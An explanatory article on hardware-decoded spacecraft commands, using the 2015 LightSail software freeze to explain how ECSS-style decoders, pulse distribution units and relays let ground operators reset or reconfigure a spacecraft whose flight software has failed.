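# Hardware-decoded spacecraft commands: recovering a spacecraft when its flight software has failed

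## What happens when a spacecraft's own software stops obeying?

A hardware-decoded command is a radio instruction that fixed electronic circuits on a spacecraft recognise and carry out without help from the spacecraft's software. Almost all commands go instead to the computer, where a program reads, checks and acts on them. Engineers have the circuits handle a few commands directly because a failed program may be unable to read the command that would restart it.

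The Planetary Society, a non-profit group in California, ran into this problem in May 2015 with LightSail, a test satellite for solar sailing (propulsion by the pressure of sunlight on a large, thin sheet). LightSail was a CubeSat, a small satellite built to a standard box format. It reached orbit on 20 May and began transmitting a packet of readings, called a beacon, every 15 seconds. The software also added each beacon to a log file, beacon.csv, which could crash the flight system when it reached 32 megabytes (Davis, 2015, *Software Glitch Pauses LightSail Test Mission*). The circuit board's manufacturer had already corrected the fault in a later software version, but LightSail did not carry it. The team received a warning late on Friday 22 May. Engineers quickly devised a fix to upload on the next pass over a ground station, but the last packet from the satellite arrived at 21:31 UTC that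 day, before they could send it.

By the afternoon of 26 May, LightSail had made 37 passes over its two ground stations, at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo and Georgia Tech. Operators had sent a reboot command on half of those passes, without success. The command had to go through the frozen processor, and a processor in that condition accepts reboot commands only sometimes, which the team called "non-deterministic". Davis compared it to a desktop computer on which clicking "reboot" fails and only the power button is left. Three days later, Davis (2015) reported in *For LightSail Test Mission, Waiting is the Hardest Part* that ground tests suggested the radio had probably stopped receiving signals at all.

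The remaining hope was a chance reboot. Charged particles sometimes strike a satellite's electronics and force a restart, and in Cal Poly's experience most CubeSats reboot within their first three weeks. At 21:21 UTC on 30 May, ten minutes short of eight days after the last packet, Cal Poly's station decoded a new beacon. *Contact! LightSail Phones Home after 8-Day Silence* (Davis, 2015) reports that the mission manager, David Spencer, concluded from the onboard timers that the spacecraft had rebooted within the past day. A charged particle is the suspected cause, but nobody proved it. Cal Poly had also been setting up its station to send the reboot command automatically every few passes, so a command may have gotten through instead, though the radio tests are evidence against this. The team opened the sail on 7 June.

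### The path of an ordinary command

A telecommand is a command sent by radio from the ground to a spacecraft. The spacecraft's receiver converts the radio signal into bits. On larger spacecraft, a separate unit called the command decoder then finds the command in those bits, checks it and routes it. According to TU Delft's lecture notes *Command & Data Handling*, the decoder normally forwards the command to the onboard computer. Flight software on the computer works out what the command calls for and sends an instruction to the right device, such as a heater or a transmitter. Many small satellites have no separate decoder, so the computer itself interprets whatever comes from the radio.

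The last part of a command's path also depends on the onboard computer. Devices on large spacecraft commonly share a set of wires called a data bus. On the long-established MIL-STD-1553 bus, a single bus controller starts every exchange, and the onboard computer generally fills that role. When the computer stops, a heater on the bus may receive no commands even if it still works.

Flight software is the set of programs that run the spacecraft during the mission. The University of Hawaii's *Software*, a textbook chapter, divides it into an operating system and application software. The operating system manages memory, schedules tasks and executes users' commands, while application software does mission-specific work such as calculating thruster firings. The European definition in iTeh Standards' *On-board control procedures* covers software on any programmable onboard computer or processor.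 A spacecraft can therefore carry flight software in several places, and a box that looks like plain electronics may depend on a program inside it.

A redundant unit is a spare copy of a component, such as a second computer, that can take over from the first. Spares protect well against a part breaking but much less against a design mistake, because the copy contains the same mistake. According to the TU Delft notes, a spare also absorbs the same total dose of radiation as its twin, whichever is in use.

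Safe mode is a minimal state in which the spacecraft keeps power, temperature and radio contact and waits for instructions from the ground. *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), requires that a spacecraft be able to sustain this state on its own for much longer than operators need to react, and it leaves operators in control of the return to normal operation. Application software often has the job of entering safe mode, so a spacecraft whose software has frozen may never enter it unless a circuit forces the change.

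A watchdog timer is a circuit that resets a computer when a countdown runs out. Software that is running properly restarts the countdown at regular intervals, so a reset occurs only if the software fails to do so in time. This requires no ground contact, which makes the watchdog a natural first defence against a freeze. *LightSail Workshop Recaps Lessons Learned from Test Mission* (Davis, July 2015) describes the LightSail team's plans after that year's flight, which included a software watchdog to check certain processes and a hardware failsafe to monitor subsystems for activity. Either would reboot the spacecraft when something was wrong. That December, the review before full system testing included a slide titled "Watchdog Timers Summary" (The Planetary Society, *LightSail Program Wraps Busy Year with Test Readiness Review*, 2015).

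### How the software fails, and whether a reboot command still works

The usual remedy for malfunctioning flight software is a reboot command that the software itself receives and carries out. The command works only if the programs that handle it are still running when it arrives.

A program crashes when it meets an instruction or value it cannot handle and stops. If the program was one application among many, the operating system keeps running, a reboot command still reaches the program that handles it, and the computer restarts. If the operating system has crashed, no program is left to read the command. LightSail's freeze seems to have been somewhere between these two cases, which would explain why the team could not predict whether the command would work.

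In an endless loop, by contrast, the program keeps repeating the same steps and never releases the processor. Flight computers often run an operating system that can interrupt one task for a more urgent one, so a reboot command gets through if the task that handles commands has higher priority than the looping one. If the looping task has higher priority, or the loop is deep in the operating system with interruptions switched off, the command sits in a queue that no program empties. A watchdog timer normally catches this, unless the loop includes the step that signals the watchdog.

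The effect of corrupted memory depends on which part is damaged. A charged particle can flip a single bit. A flip in an old log entry doesn't affect the reboot command, but a flip in the code that reads commands can disable it. A reboot repairs only the working memory, which the computer refills from permanent storage at each start. If the stored copy is damaged, the computer loads the damage again. ECSS requires enough memory for at least two complete copies of the software per processor module, so that a single failure does not destroy the only good copy.

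When the file system is full, a reboot command usually still works, because reading and executing it needs no free space. It fails if the command-handling program must first write a log entry and stalls on the write. Even when the reboot works, the software may fail again at the same point until somebody deletes some files, because the files are still there after the restart. ECSS requires a file system and its contents to survive a cold restart so that operators do not lose data. On LightSail, however, Davis expected a reboot to clear beacon.csv and give the team a couple of days to install the fix.

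A reboot command is useless when the computer is already rebooting repeatedly. The computer starts, meets the same fault and resets, so a command that arrives while the software is briefly running only causes another reboot. Operators need a different action, such as a start from another stored copy of the software or from the spare computer. Spares can fall into the same pattern, and ECSS requires onboard fault management to avoid switching endlessly between a unit and its twin. Even successful reboots take up operating time. LightSail rebooted often, and its operators spent several minutes of many critical passes turning the radio back on and restoring the previous state.

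Software that runs but rejects commands may be the most awkward case. ECSS requires that an invalid command fail at the acceptance stage and go no further. If a wrong setting or a damaged table makes valid commands look invalid, the reboot command fails the same check as all the others. The watchdog does not act because the software still signals it on time, and the readings sent to the ground may look normal. Some spacecraft carry a separate timer that starts a recovery when no valid command has arrived for a set period. Without one, this state can last indefinitely.

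Operators often cannot tell which of these failures they face, because several of them cause the same loss of signal. LightSail lost contact a second time shortly after its solar panels opened. The working theory at the time was that the power system had tripped into a protective mode, which restarting the computer would not obviously have fixed.

### The circular dependency

A command cannot repair a failed part that it depends on. Operators can check a command by listing every part that must work between the ground antenna and the effect they want. If the failed part is on the list, the command does nothing, and repeating it helps only if the part briefly recovers by itself. Otherwise, the command can still work, however badly the part has failed. This applies whatever the command's purpose, so "restart the computer" fails just as "turn on the camera" does if both depend on the same frozen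 program.

Even a working spare computer is no help if the command to switch it on must pass through the computer that has failed. Onboard recovery functions have the same weakness. The TU Delft notes describe detecting, isolating and recovering from faults as typically a major task of the onboard computer, so the unit responsible for recovery is often the one that has failed. ECSS arranges fault handling in levels, with each level passing the faults it cannot resolve to the next and the ground at the top. This arrangement is of little use if the ground's commands must pass through the level that failed.

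The solution is a second command route that doesn't depend on flight software. ECSS requires that commands be available for all onboard equipment under all anticipated conditions. According to a note to that requirement, this means there must be special commands to re-establish command processing after a processor failure. The command decoder must be able to issue these commands, such as a processor reset, directly and without onboard software. TU Delft's version of the route typically uses only analogue components, which radiation disturbs less, and sends pulses or tones to the subsystems over simple electrical links. It serves a limited set of critical functions, such as switching a subsystem on or off. ECSS also allows these high-priority hardware commands, and nothing else, to interrupt a spacecraft's transition into safe mode once it has begun.

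A hardware command decoder would have helped LightSail only if the radio was still receiving, and ground tests suggested that the freeze had shut off reception. The whole command path, from the antenna to the decoder, has to work without the flight software.

Agencies have several names for a hardware-decoded command. ECSS uses "essential telecommand" for one that reaches its destination without onboard software, and "high priority command" for an electrical pulse that a dedicated circuit, the command pulse distribution unit, routes straight to hardware. Other engineers use "direct command" or "critical relay command". Two similar ECSS terms mean something different. A "critical telecommand" is any command that activates a mission-critical function, whatever route it takes. A "device telecommand" is one that hardware executes, such as an order to switch a relay, but it may reach that hardware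 over the data bus, which the onboard computer controls.

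## How does a radio command move a relay without any software?

A hardware-decoded command passes through a chain of circuits that each do one fixed job without running a program. The circuits find the bits in the radio signal, correct any errors, check the frame around the bits, read an address and send a pulse down a wire.

In European designs, two standards define the chain. ECSS's *Space data links* (2008) covers the radio link, up to the point where checked data leave the command decoder. A draft revision of the packet standard, dated 11 December (ECSS, 2024), covers the command pulse distribution unit (CPDU). ECSS has cancelled the 2008 document and replaced it in March 2021 with three standards from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), an international body. The older text still describes the same chain. It differed from the CCSDS rules of its day mainly in making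 several of their options compulsory.

### Finding and correcting the bits

The ground station first sends an acquisition sequence of at least 128 alternating ones and zeros. The onboard receiver uses the alternation to find where each bit begins and ends, with a 0.9999 probability of success after 128 bits. If it fails, the command goes no further.

The decoder then compares the stream, one bit at a time, with a fixed 16-bit start pattern, EB90 in hexadecimal (each character stands for four bits). It accepts the pattern with one wrong bit, but if two are wrong, it misses the start and therefore the whole transmission.

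After the start pattern, the data arrive in code blocks of 64 bits. Each block holds 56 bits of data, seven parity bits and a filler bit. Ground equipment calculates the parity bits from the data by a fixed rule, and a circuit on the spacecraft repeats the calculation. If one bit is wrong, the circuit locates it and flips it back. If two bits are wrong, the circuit detects the error but cannot locate it, so it rejects the block, drops the rest of the transmission and goes back to searching for a start pattern.

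The decoder usually fails to detect three wrong bits in a block. ECSS reports a simulation that tried every combination of up to four errors in a block. The decoder corrected all 63 single errors and detected all 1,953 double errors, but it detected only 651 of the 39,711 triple errors. In the other 39,060 cases, it treated the three errors as a single error, flipped a fourth bit and passed on a block with four errors. The next stage therefore needs its own check.

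The same code also marks the end of a transmission. The last 64 bits form a tail pattern that the decoder cannot correct, so it rejects the pattern like any damaged block and returns to its search. This lets the decoder stop in the right place without counting the blocks.

### Checking the frame and reading the address

The corrected blocks form a candidate frame, which consists of a five-octet header, a data field and a two-octet checksum (an octet is eight bits). The decoder discards the frame if it is shorter than the length given in its header. Next it recalculates the checksum and discards the frame if the result does not match. Then it reads the rest of the header and discards any frame with an unknown format version, an invalid combination of flags, another spacecraft's identifier or an unused virtual channel.

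A virtual channel is one of several separate streams of frames that share a radio link. Spacecraft with two decoders can use the channel number to choose between them. Both decoders receive every frame, and each discards those meant for the other. Designers normally avoid channel numbers of all zeros or all ones, because a dead or unpowered decoder can produce those values in its status reports.

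The first octet of data in the frame gives the number of a multiplexer access point, one of up to 64 destinations on a virtual channel. In hardware, an access point can be a physical connection to a particular unit. At this stage, hardware-decoded commands take a different route from ordinary commands, which go on to the onboard computer. According to ECSS, access point 0 usually leads to a CPDU connected to its own decoder, with no cross-connection to the other decoder.

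| Stage | What the circuits check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Enough signal to time the bits | The decoder gets no usable data |
| Start search | The 16-bit start pattern, with at most one wrong bit | The decoder misses the transmission |
| Code blocks | Parity of each 64-bit block | One wrong bit: the decoder corrects it. Two: it drops the rest of the transmission |
| Frame | Length, checksum, format, flags, spacecraft and virtual channel | The decoder discards the frame |
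| Sequence (ordinary frames only) | The frame's number against an onboard counter | The decoder discards the frame and may refuse those that follow |
| CPDU | Access point, application identifier, packet format and checksum | The unit sends no pulse |

### Why a recovery command should skip the sequence check

Each ordinary frame carries a number from 0 to 255, and the decoder accepts the frame only if that number matches its counter, which holds the number due next. This prevents gaps, repeats and changes of order, which matter a great deal when operators send a long series of commands or new software in parts.

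The decoder reports its counter to the ground in a 32-bit status word, sent as part of the telemetry (the data a spacecraft sends down). The ground system keeps a copy of each frame until the status word confirms that it arrived, and resends the frame if no confirmation comes. After a set number of attempts, it stops and alerts the operators.

The arrangement works as long as the ground and the spacecraft have the same count. Suppose a power interruption has reset the onboard counter to 0 while the ground is about to send frame 140, and the mission uses a window of 100 numbers, 50 on either side of the boundary between the last number accepted and the next one due. The decoder would accept frame 0. It would discard frames 1 to 49 and ask for the missing frames again, and it would discard frames 206 to 255 as old. Frame 140 falls outside the window, so the decoder enters a state called lockout,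 in which it discards every ordinary frame, even one with the right number.

Operators can normally fix a lockout on a nearby spacecraft in a minute or two by sending one control frame to end it and another to set the counter. They know to do this because the status word shows the lockout. If a failed computer has stopped the telemetry, however, operators can see neither the lockout nor the counter.

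A frozen computer can also block ordinary frames even when the count is correct, because the decoder stops accepting them when it has no free buffer. If the computer is supposed to empty that buffer, its failure can block every ordinary frame on that virtual channel, including one that carries a restart command.

Bypass frames solve both problems. One bit in the frame header makes the decoder skip the comparison with the counter. The decoder then accepts the frame in any state, including lockout, if it passes all the other checks. ECSS intends this service for exceptional circumstances, "typically during spacecraft recovery operations". The service is called "expedited" in the standard, although bypass frames travel no faster than others.

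The ground system does not automatically resend bypass frames. The status word includes only the last two bits of the count of accepted bypass frames, so four accepted frames look the same as none. Operators who get no telemetry can send the command several times. This is harmless if the pulse moves a relay to a fixed position, since a second "on" pulse leaves the relay on. But a repeated reset pulse restarts a computer that may be halfway through starting up, so operators need to leave enough time between attempts. An old bypass frame that a stranger recorded and retransmitted would pass the same checks, which is one reason for command authentication, a cryptographic check on the sender.

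### The pulse instruction

Once the data reach the CPDU, very little remains to interpret. ECSS describes the CPDU as a simple unit that gives the ground direct access to equipment, for example to reset a radio transponder or a sensor. Each instruction it receives is 16 bits long. Twelve bits give the number of an output line, one bit is in reserve, and three bits give an exponent *n* between 0 and 7. The unit then puts a pulse on that line for a time of

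pulse length = *u* × 2ⁿ,

where *u* is a fixed unit of time between 10 and 15 milliseconds, which the supplier declares for each CPDU.

| *n* | Pulse with a 10 ms unit | Pulse with a 15 ms unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| 1 | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| 2 | 40 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 80 ms | 120 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 240 ms |
| 5 | 320 ms | 480 ms |
| 6 | 640 ms | 960 ms |
| 7 | 1.28 s | 1.92 s |

Doubling the pulse length at each step suits a simple circuit, since three bits can then select pulses from very short to almost two seconds long. Twelve bits allow up to 4,096 line numbers, though a supplier may provide outputs for only some of them and the spacecraft's designers may connect fewer still.

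Suppose line 37 leads to the relay that switches on a spare computer, and the relay needs a 40-millisecond pulse. With a 10-millisecond unit, *n* must be 2. The number 37 in twelve bits is 0000 0010 0101, or 025 in hexadecimal. The reserved bit (0) and the exponent (010) make up the last four bits, 0010, or 2, so the whole instruction is 0252 in hexadecimal.

The instruction travels in a packet, the standard container for commands and telemetry. If the CPDU has application identifier 2 (its address among the onboard units) and the packet's own counter is at 0, the packet has these ten octets:

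| Octets | Hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1002 | Format version 0, telecommand, no second header, application identifier 2 |
| 3–4 | C000 | Complete packet in one piece, packet count 0 |
| 5–6 | 0003 | Length of what follows the header: four octets, which the format writes as 3 |
| 7–8 | 0252 | Line 37, reserved bit 0, exponent 2 |
| 9–10 | 97DC | Checksum |

The checksum is the remainder of a long division. The ground treats the first eight octets as one binary number and divides it by a fixed 17-bit pattern, which ECSS writes as the polynomial *x*¹⁶ + *x*¹² + *x*⁵ + 1. The division needs no carrying, so a shift register and a few logic gates can do it. The register starts with all its bits set to one, and after 64 bits of this packet it holds 97DC. On the spacecraft, the same calculation over all ten octets gives zero if the packet is intact.

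Suppose noise flips one bit and turns 0252 into 0242, the instruction for line 36. The altered packet would need the checksum 85ED, but it still ends in 97DC, so the division leaves a remainder and neither relay moves.

The ground adds several more layers to the packet for the radio link. One octet in front identifies the access point, and the frame header and frame checksum add seven more, bringing the total to 18 octets. These fill two code blocks and part of a third. With the start and tail patterns, the transmission comes to 34 octets, or 272 bits, and the acquisition sequence brings it to 400 bits. Only 16 of those bits specify the action. The whole transmission lasts 0.4 seconds at 1,000 bits per second and 40 seconds at 10 bits per second.

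A packet can also carry several instructions. The CPDU's supplier declares the maximum number, which ECSS allows to be between 12 and 504. The upper limit is the number that fits in the largest permitted frame.

### From the pulse to the relay

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current in a coil creates a magnetic field, which pulls on a small piece of iron called the armature. As the armature moves, the electrical contacts it carries open or close a second circuit, such as a computer's power supply. In an ordinary relay, a spring pushes the armature back when the current stops, so the coil needs power for as long as the switch must stay on.

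In a latching relay, a permanent magnet or a mechanical catch holds the armature where the last pulse left it, so it does not spring back. Many designs have two coils, one for each direction, and each coil can have its own CPDU line. In the example, a pulse on line 37 connects the spare computer and a pulse on another line disconnects it.

The pulse must last long enough for current to build up in the coil and for the armature to finish moving. If the pulse is too short, the relay may not switch, and if it is too long, the coil can overheat. ECSS therefore requires the spacecraft's designers to declare a minimum and a maximum pulse length for every connected line.

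The relay holds its position between pulses without power or software. The spare computer stays connected even if the CPDU loses power a moment after the pulse, and a charged particle that flips a bit in memory does not move the armature. The drawback is that a relay in the wrong position also stays there until another pulse arrives.

Some lines lead to a reset input instead. There the pulse itself is the whole action, and the equipment starts again once it ends.

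Flight software can sometimes use the same lines. ECSS allows an onboard program to pass requests to a CPDU, which is useful when the computer is working and the ground is out of contact. The ground can still move the relay without the software, but software with this access could move it back.

### How often an error gets through

According to ECSS, the packet checksum fails to detect about 1.53 in 100,000 errors. The checksum is 16 bits long and has 65,536 possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled packet has about one chance in 65,536 of ending in the right one. The checksum is more reliable when there is less damage. It always detects an odd number of wrong bits, two wrong bits up to 65,535 positions apart, and any single burst of errors no more than 16 bits long.

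The figure applies only to packets that are already damaged when they reach the check, not to all commands. The code blocks and the frame checksum remove nearly all damaged packets before that point. For frames of two to ten code blocks, on a link that gets one bit in 10,000 wrong, ECSS puts the probability of an undetected error between about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 1 × 10⁻¹⁸.

By ECSS's formulas, the example's three-block transmission has about an 8 in 100,000 chance of being rejected on the same link, which is about a thousand trillion times the probability of an undetected error. This risk is acceptable because operators can resend a rejected command. If rejections are independent, the chance that two transmissions both fail is about six in a billion.

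These calculations assume random noise and a receiver that has already synchronised with the signal. A tumbling spacecraft whose antenna points away from Earth will do much worse. The checksums also do not protect against an operator selecting line 36 by mistake, because the ground system calculates a valid checksum for the wrong command.

The CCSDS rules of the time let missions omit the frame checksum. They also let missions run the decoder in a mode that detected up to three wrong bits in a block without correcting any. A decoder in that mode rejects more commands on a noisy link but accepts fewer damaged blocks.

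### Putting the chain on a chip

All of these steps are simple enough to fit on a single chip. The datasheet *MA28140* describes a telecommand decoder with the CPDU built in. Its designers judged this more reliable than an external CPDU for directly commanding a spacecraft's reconfiguration, which the datasheet describes as a critical function. The CPDU responds only to commands that use access point 0 and one application identifier, which each mission stores in read-only memory. It also generates a 16-bit status word that operators can check after a command.

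The MA28140's CPDU also rejects any command that arrives in more than one piece. Ordinary commands can be too long for a single frame. In the datasheet's example, a 256-octet packet travels in two transmissions of 306 and 34 octets. Some circuit or program then has to store the first piece until the second arrives. The reassembly circuit that ECSS specifies can enter a lockout of its own if the pieces arrive in the wrong order. A ten-octet pulse command needs no reassembly, so it avoids this lockout.

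Mobility Engineering's *Hardware-Command-Decoding ASIC* (1998) describes another such chip (an ASIC is a chip made for one application). The chip decodes uplinked commands using part of the CCSDS protocol and replaces several separate circuits, which saves space and power. It comes in a 256-pin package and resists permanent radiation damage and bit flips. A ground version might decode commands for a mobile robot, according to the article.

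More recent designs are written as code. The European Space Agency's *PDEC*, which the agency licenses for its own programmes, is a decoder and pulse distribution module that Sandi Habinc of Gaisler Research wrote in 2003 in VHDL, a language for describing circuits. On one programmable chip, the complete design uses 5,877 small logic tables and 3,241 one-bit storage cells. It is tiny compared with a flight computer, which makes it much easier to test thoroughly.

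Describing the circuit in code blurs the line between hardware and software a little, because a VHDL design can contain a logic mistake just as a program can. Some programmable chips also load their wiring pattern into ordinary memory cells each time they start, so radiation can alter the circuit itself, while others have permanent connections. Engineers who want a command path that survives computer failures therefore need to know how the decoder chip stores its design.

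### The Space Shuttle's route through its computers

In the Space Shuttle, by contrast, a program has to run between the receiver and the equipment. *Commanding 1102* (Brown, Merritt and Dell'Osso, 1988), a NASA training workbook for flight controllers, traces a command from the Shuttle's receiver through a signal processor and a multiplexer (a unit that connects many lines to one) to one of the general-purpose computers. The computer validates and decodes the command, then sends it through a second multiplexer to the equipment. The last step can look much like the European one, because the multiplexer's on/off outputs can also operate a relay.

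That program offered a check that a CPDU does not. For what the workbook calls a two-stage command, the computer stored the command and radioed a copy back to the ground, where a program or a controller compared it with the original. The ground sent a second command to execute it only after this comparison. This catches transmission errors that satisfy a checksum. It doesn't stop a careless controller, because the ground system allowed manual execution of a command that the Shuttle had stored incorrectly.

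The Shuttle needed a working computer to store, return and execute the command, and a working link in both directions. A CPDU pulse needs only the uplink, and it starts as soon as the packet passes its checks. Dependence on computers was easier to accept on the Shuttle because it carried five of them, each with its own command address, and had a crew who could operate equipment from keyboards and panel switches.

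## Which functions are given a hardware-decoded command?

ECSS requires that the ground can command each device on a spacecraft individually, but accepts ordinary data-bus commands for nearly all of them. A direct line from the command decoder goes only to the few functions operators need when the computer cannot relay commands. ECSS gives five examples: processor power, processor reset, the watchdog timer, the reconfiguration module and transmitter power. The reconfiguration module is a circuit that switches the spacecraft to its spare units when an alarm, such as the watchdog, goes off. TU Delft's *Command & Data Handling* adds power switching for other subsystems and resetting a subsystem's settings to their defaults.

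Boot image selection and load shedding are also natural candidates. A boot image is the stored copy of the software that a computer loads when it starts. ECSS requires a single command to select it but doesn't specify how that command must be routed. A direct line is worth having here because a computer that crashes during start-up can't carry out a command to load a different image. Load shedding means cutting off equipment to save power.

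| Function | What the pulse does | When operators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor reset | Restarts the computer | The software has frozen |
| Processor power on or off | Connects or disconnects a computer | The spare must take over, or a faulty computer interferes with it |
| Boot image selection | Sets which copy of the software loads at the next start | One copy is damaged or contains an error |
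| Transmitter on or off | Connects or disconnects a transmitter | The ground receives no signal |
| Power to another unit on or off | Connects or disconnects an instrument or heater, for example | Power is short, or a faulty unit drains it |
| Watchdog on or off | Allows or blocks automatic resets | The watchdog keeps resetting a healthy computer |
| Reconfiguration module on or off | Allows or blocks automatic changes to spare units | The module switches away from working units |

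A single relay can switch a spacecraft to its spare computer. NEAR, a NASA spacecraft that went into orbit around the asteroid Eros in 2000, carried two command and telemetry processors, and both ran and decoded commands throughout the mission. According to the mission description in NASA's Planetary Data System archive, the position of one relay selected which processor controlled the telemetry, the data recorders and the data bus. The spare didn't have to start up first, and it could decode commands even if the other processor wasn't working.

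Load shedding is usually automatic, because a severe power shortage stops the main computer and any recovery program on it. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes how the power subsystem on Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter, would respond to a voltage drop. It would isolate the generators, cut off all non-essential equipment, restore the voltage and turn the essential equipment back on. Cassini's telemetry took well over an hour to reach Earth, so operators could not have done this in time. A hardware-decoded command is more useful afterwards, for turning off a faulty unit that the automatic response has left on.

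The commands that disable protection are needed because a faulty watchdog can repeatedly reset a healthy computer, and a reconfiguration module that relies on a bad sensor can stop using a working unit. ECSS therefore requires that operators be able to disable any onboard fault-management function except passive hardware such as a fuse. In normal modes, a disabled function must stay disabled until operators enable it again, so if they forget, the spacecraft cannot recover automatically from the next computer freeze.

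### What qualifies a function for a direct line

Hardware-decoded commands are needed only until the software accepts ordinary commands again, since operators can do everything else with those. A camera can wait until then, so it doesn't need a hardware-decoded command. Heaters are a harder case. Morgan points out that a spacecraft whose propellant freezes can no longer manoeuvre and eventually loses its alignment with Earth, so a slow recovery may come too late. Designers can often solve this with a thermostat, which needs neither software nor a command.

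The command must also work when nobody knows what state the spacecraft is in. If alternate pulses on the same line turned computer B on and off, an operator who didn't know whether B was on could turn it off by mistake. ECSS rules out such commands by requiring that a command have the same meaning for the whole mission, so "on" and "off" need separate lines.

Operators also cannot reliably infer the equipment's present state from the last command sent. Cassini had 192 solid-state power switches, which cosmic rays could trip without a command. Morgan had counted 33 such trips when the paper was written. ECSS allows ordinary commands that are safe only in certain configurations, as long as operators can tell from routine telemetry when to send them. That telemetry is often missing during a computer failure, so such commands are a poor choice for the direct channel.

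Operators who get no reply will send a command again, so repeating it must do no harm. ECSS requires that repeating a command never permanently damage or disable an onboard function. Relay pulses and well-spaced reset pulses meet this requirement.

Finally, the command can't need any information beyond the line number and the pulse length, because an instruction in ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024) has no room for more. Each choice therefore has to be built into the wiring. Choosing between two boot images takes one latching relay with two lines, and choosing among eight takes three relays and six lines. A command to store a new value is much less suitable, because a wrong value could be worse than none. ECSS requires a separate command to put mission-critical values into effect, so that operators can check them first.

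These rules also explain why the list of examples includes a line to turn off a transmitter but none to turn off a receiver. ECSS forbids any command that could permanently end the spacecraft's ability to receive commands, and it requires two active receivers at all times. Similarly, it allows mission-critical power controls to switch over to a spare path but never to switch off. Operators can safely turn off a computer because the decoder stays on and can turn it back on, but if they cut power to the decoder, no later command could restore it.

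### What a pulse cannot do

A pulse unit checks only that a command is valid. Flight software can refuse to enter a mode if the conditions for it aren't met, and ECSS requires the spacecraft to prevent forbidden mode changes. The pulse unit tests no such conditions, so if an operator sends a correctly coded command to turn off the only working computer, the unit turns it off.

The unit also cannot run a timed sequence. A packet may hold many instructions, but none of them can make the unit wait ten minutes or continue only if the voltage has recovered. Cassini's response to a voltage drop needs such conditions, because the power subsystem must restore the voltage before it reconnects anything. With only pulses, people on the ground must do the waiting and checking.

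Hardware-decoded commands cannot control pointing for a similar reason. To point an antenna at Earth, a spacecraft repeatedly measures its orientation, calculates the error and adjusts its thrusters or spinning wheels. A pulse could open a thruster valve for a second, but the spacecraft would keep turning after the valve closed, since there is no air to slow it down. To stop the turn, something would have to measure the rotation and fire another thruster at the right moment. It is usually better to restart a computer that can do this.

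A pulse can't repair code either, because a correction consists of data that must go to particular places in memory, and a pulse instruction has no room for it. ECSS requires that operators be able to correct software in working memory or permanent storage, but a running program has to receive and write the correction. The direct channel can start a processor on which such a program runs.

### What each extra line costs

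Each command line needs an output circuit, wires, connector pins and usually a relay coil. Switching ten units on and off takes 20 lines, and ECSS requires redundant and independent hardware for these commands, which doubles the output circuits to 40. Dynex's *MAS28140* datasheet describes a decoder chip that can manage 256 pulse outputs through its pulse interface, far fewer than the 4,096 that the instruction format allows. Even 256 would require a great deal of wiring.

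The programme must also test each line to confirm that the pulse moves the intended relay, that the shortest and longest permitted pulses both work, and that nothing else on the spacecraft reacts. ECSS requires that no single unintentional command to one function cause a failure in another. Twenty lines form 190 pairs and 256 lines form 32,640, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Aerospace Corporation's *Malicious Use of hardware commands*, part of a guide to spacecraft security, requires a programme to check that all its hardware commands are as expected. A forgotten line from an early test version would fail that check.

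More lines also mean more ways to cause an accident, because an operator can select the wrong one or an output circuit can fail and send a pulse by itself. The magnets in latching relays could also disturb Cassini's magnetometer, an instrument for measuring faint magnetic fields. Morgan reports that engineers arranged the latching relays of the spacecraft's power system in pairs with opposite poles so that their fields cancelled, and added a small magnet where the number was odd.

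### Reset or switch over?

A reset refreshes only the working memory and the processor's momentary state. It clears passing faults, such as an overflowed counter or two tasks that are each waiting for the other, but not faults in the stored software, settings or files. It also can't fix a broken part, or a sensor that keeps sending values the software can't handle.

Switching to the spare computer gets around a broken part, but not a faulty program that both computers run or a bad setting that both read from shared storage.

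The timing of a second crash helps operators tell a passing fault from a lasting one. If random particle strikes crash a computer once a year on average, the chance of another such crash within a minute of a restart is about one in 526,000. If the computer crashes twice at the same point, a lasting cause is far more likely. This reasoning is weaker during a solar storm, when strikes are more frequent.

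Cassini's record suggests that stored faults are common. Morgan lists six times Cassini entered safe mode up to November 2010. Cosmic rays caused two, and a misalignment between two star sensors caused another. The other three came from stored information: an attitude-control setting that was too sensitive, a command sequence that lacked a telemetry mode and another that lacked a pointing direction. Most of the six were not computer failures, so the count is only a rough guide to what a reset can cure. Cassini's safe mode ended the running command sequence, which kept a fault in that sequence from recurring.

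### Telemetry without software

Operators need to see the result of one command before they choose the next. For most commands, ECSS requires a report that the spacecraft has accepted them, but it exempts commands that hardware alone carries out, so operators have to confirm those by their effect. ECSS requires a command's effect to be visible in telemetry that is available whenever the command can work.

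For commands to the computer or the radio, this calls for what ECSS calls "high priority telemetry", a set of readings that circuits normally collect and send without a processor. It covers the state of the onboard computer equipment, the radio and the critical latching current limiters, electronic switches that cut off a unit when it draws too much current and keep it off. This telemetry must be available whenever a transmitter is on, even if the application software isn't running. The spacecraft does not store it, so operators see it only while they are in contact.

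### A recovery, step by step

Suppose a spacecraft has direct lines for all the functions in the table above and two computers, A and B, each with two boot images. While computer A is in control, its ordinary telemetry stops and it does not answer ordinary commands.

Operators first check whether the ground station still receives a radio signal. If it didn't, they would send "transmitter on". In this case it does, and the hardware telemetry shows that computer A has power and draws a normal current, so its software has probably frozen. Without the hardware readings, operators could not tell a frozen computer from one that had lost power.

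Operators send a reset pulse to A. A change in a status reading confirms that the pulse arrived. Ordinary telemetry returns, runs for 40 seconds and stops again. If operators are quick, they can use that time to collect two kinds of report that ECSS requires: a boot report with the results of the computer's self-test, and a death report with data the software saved about the failure. The death report may be missing or incomplete, because a frozen program may not have been able to write it.

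They reset A once more, and it again crashes after 40 seconds. This points to a lasting cause, so they select the other boot image and send another reset, because the selection takes effect only when the computer restarts. If A crashes a third time, the second image may have the same problem, or the selection pulse may have failed and the computer may have loaded the first image again. A hardware reading of the relay's position shows which image was selected. The software's version report also shows which image loaded, if the program runs long enough to send it and the two versions differ.

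The other image protects against damage to the stored software and, if it is an older version, against an error in a recent update. In this example the relay has moved and A still crashes after 40 seconds, so the remaining possible causes are A's electronics, an error in both versions, and stored data that both versions read.

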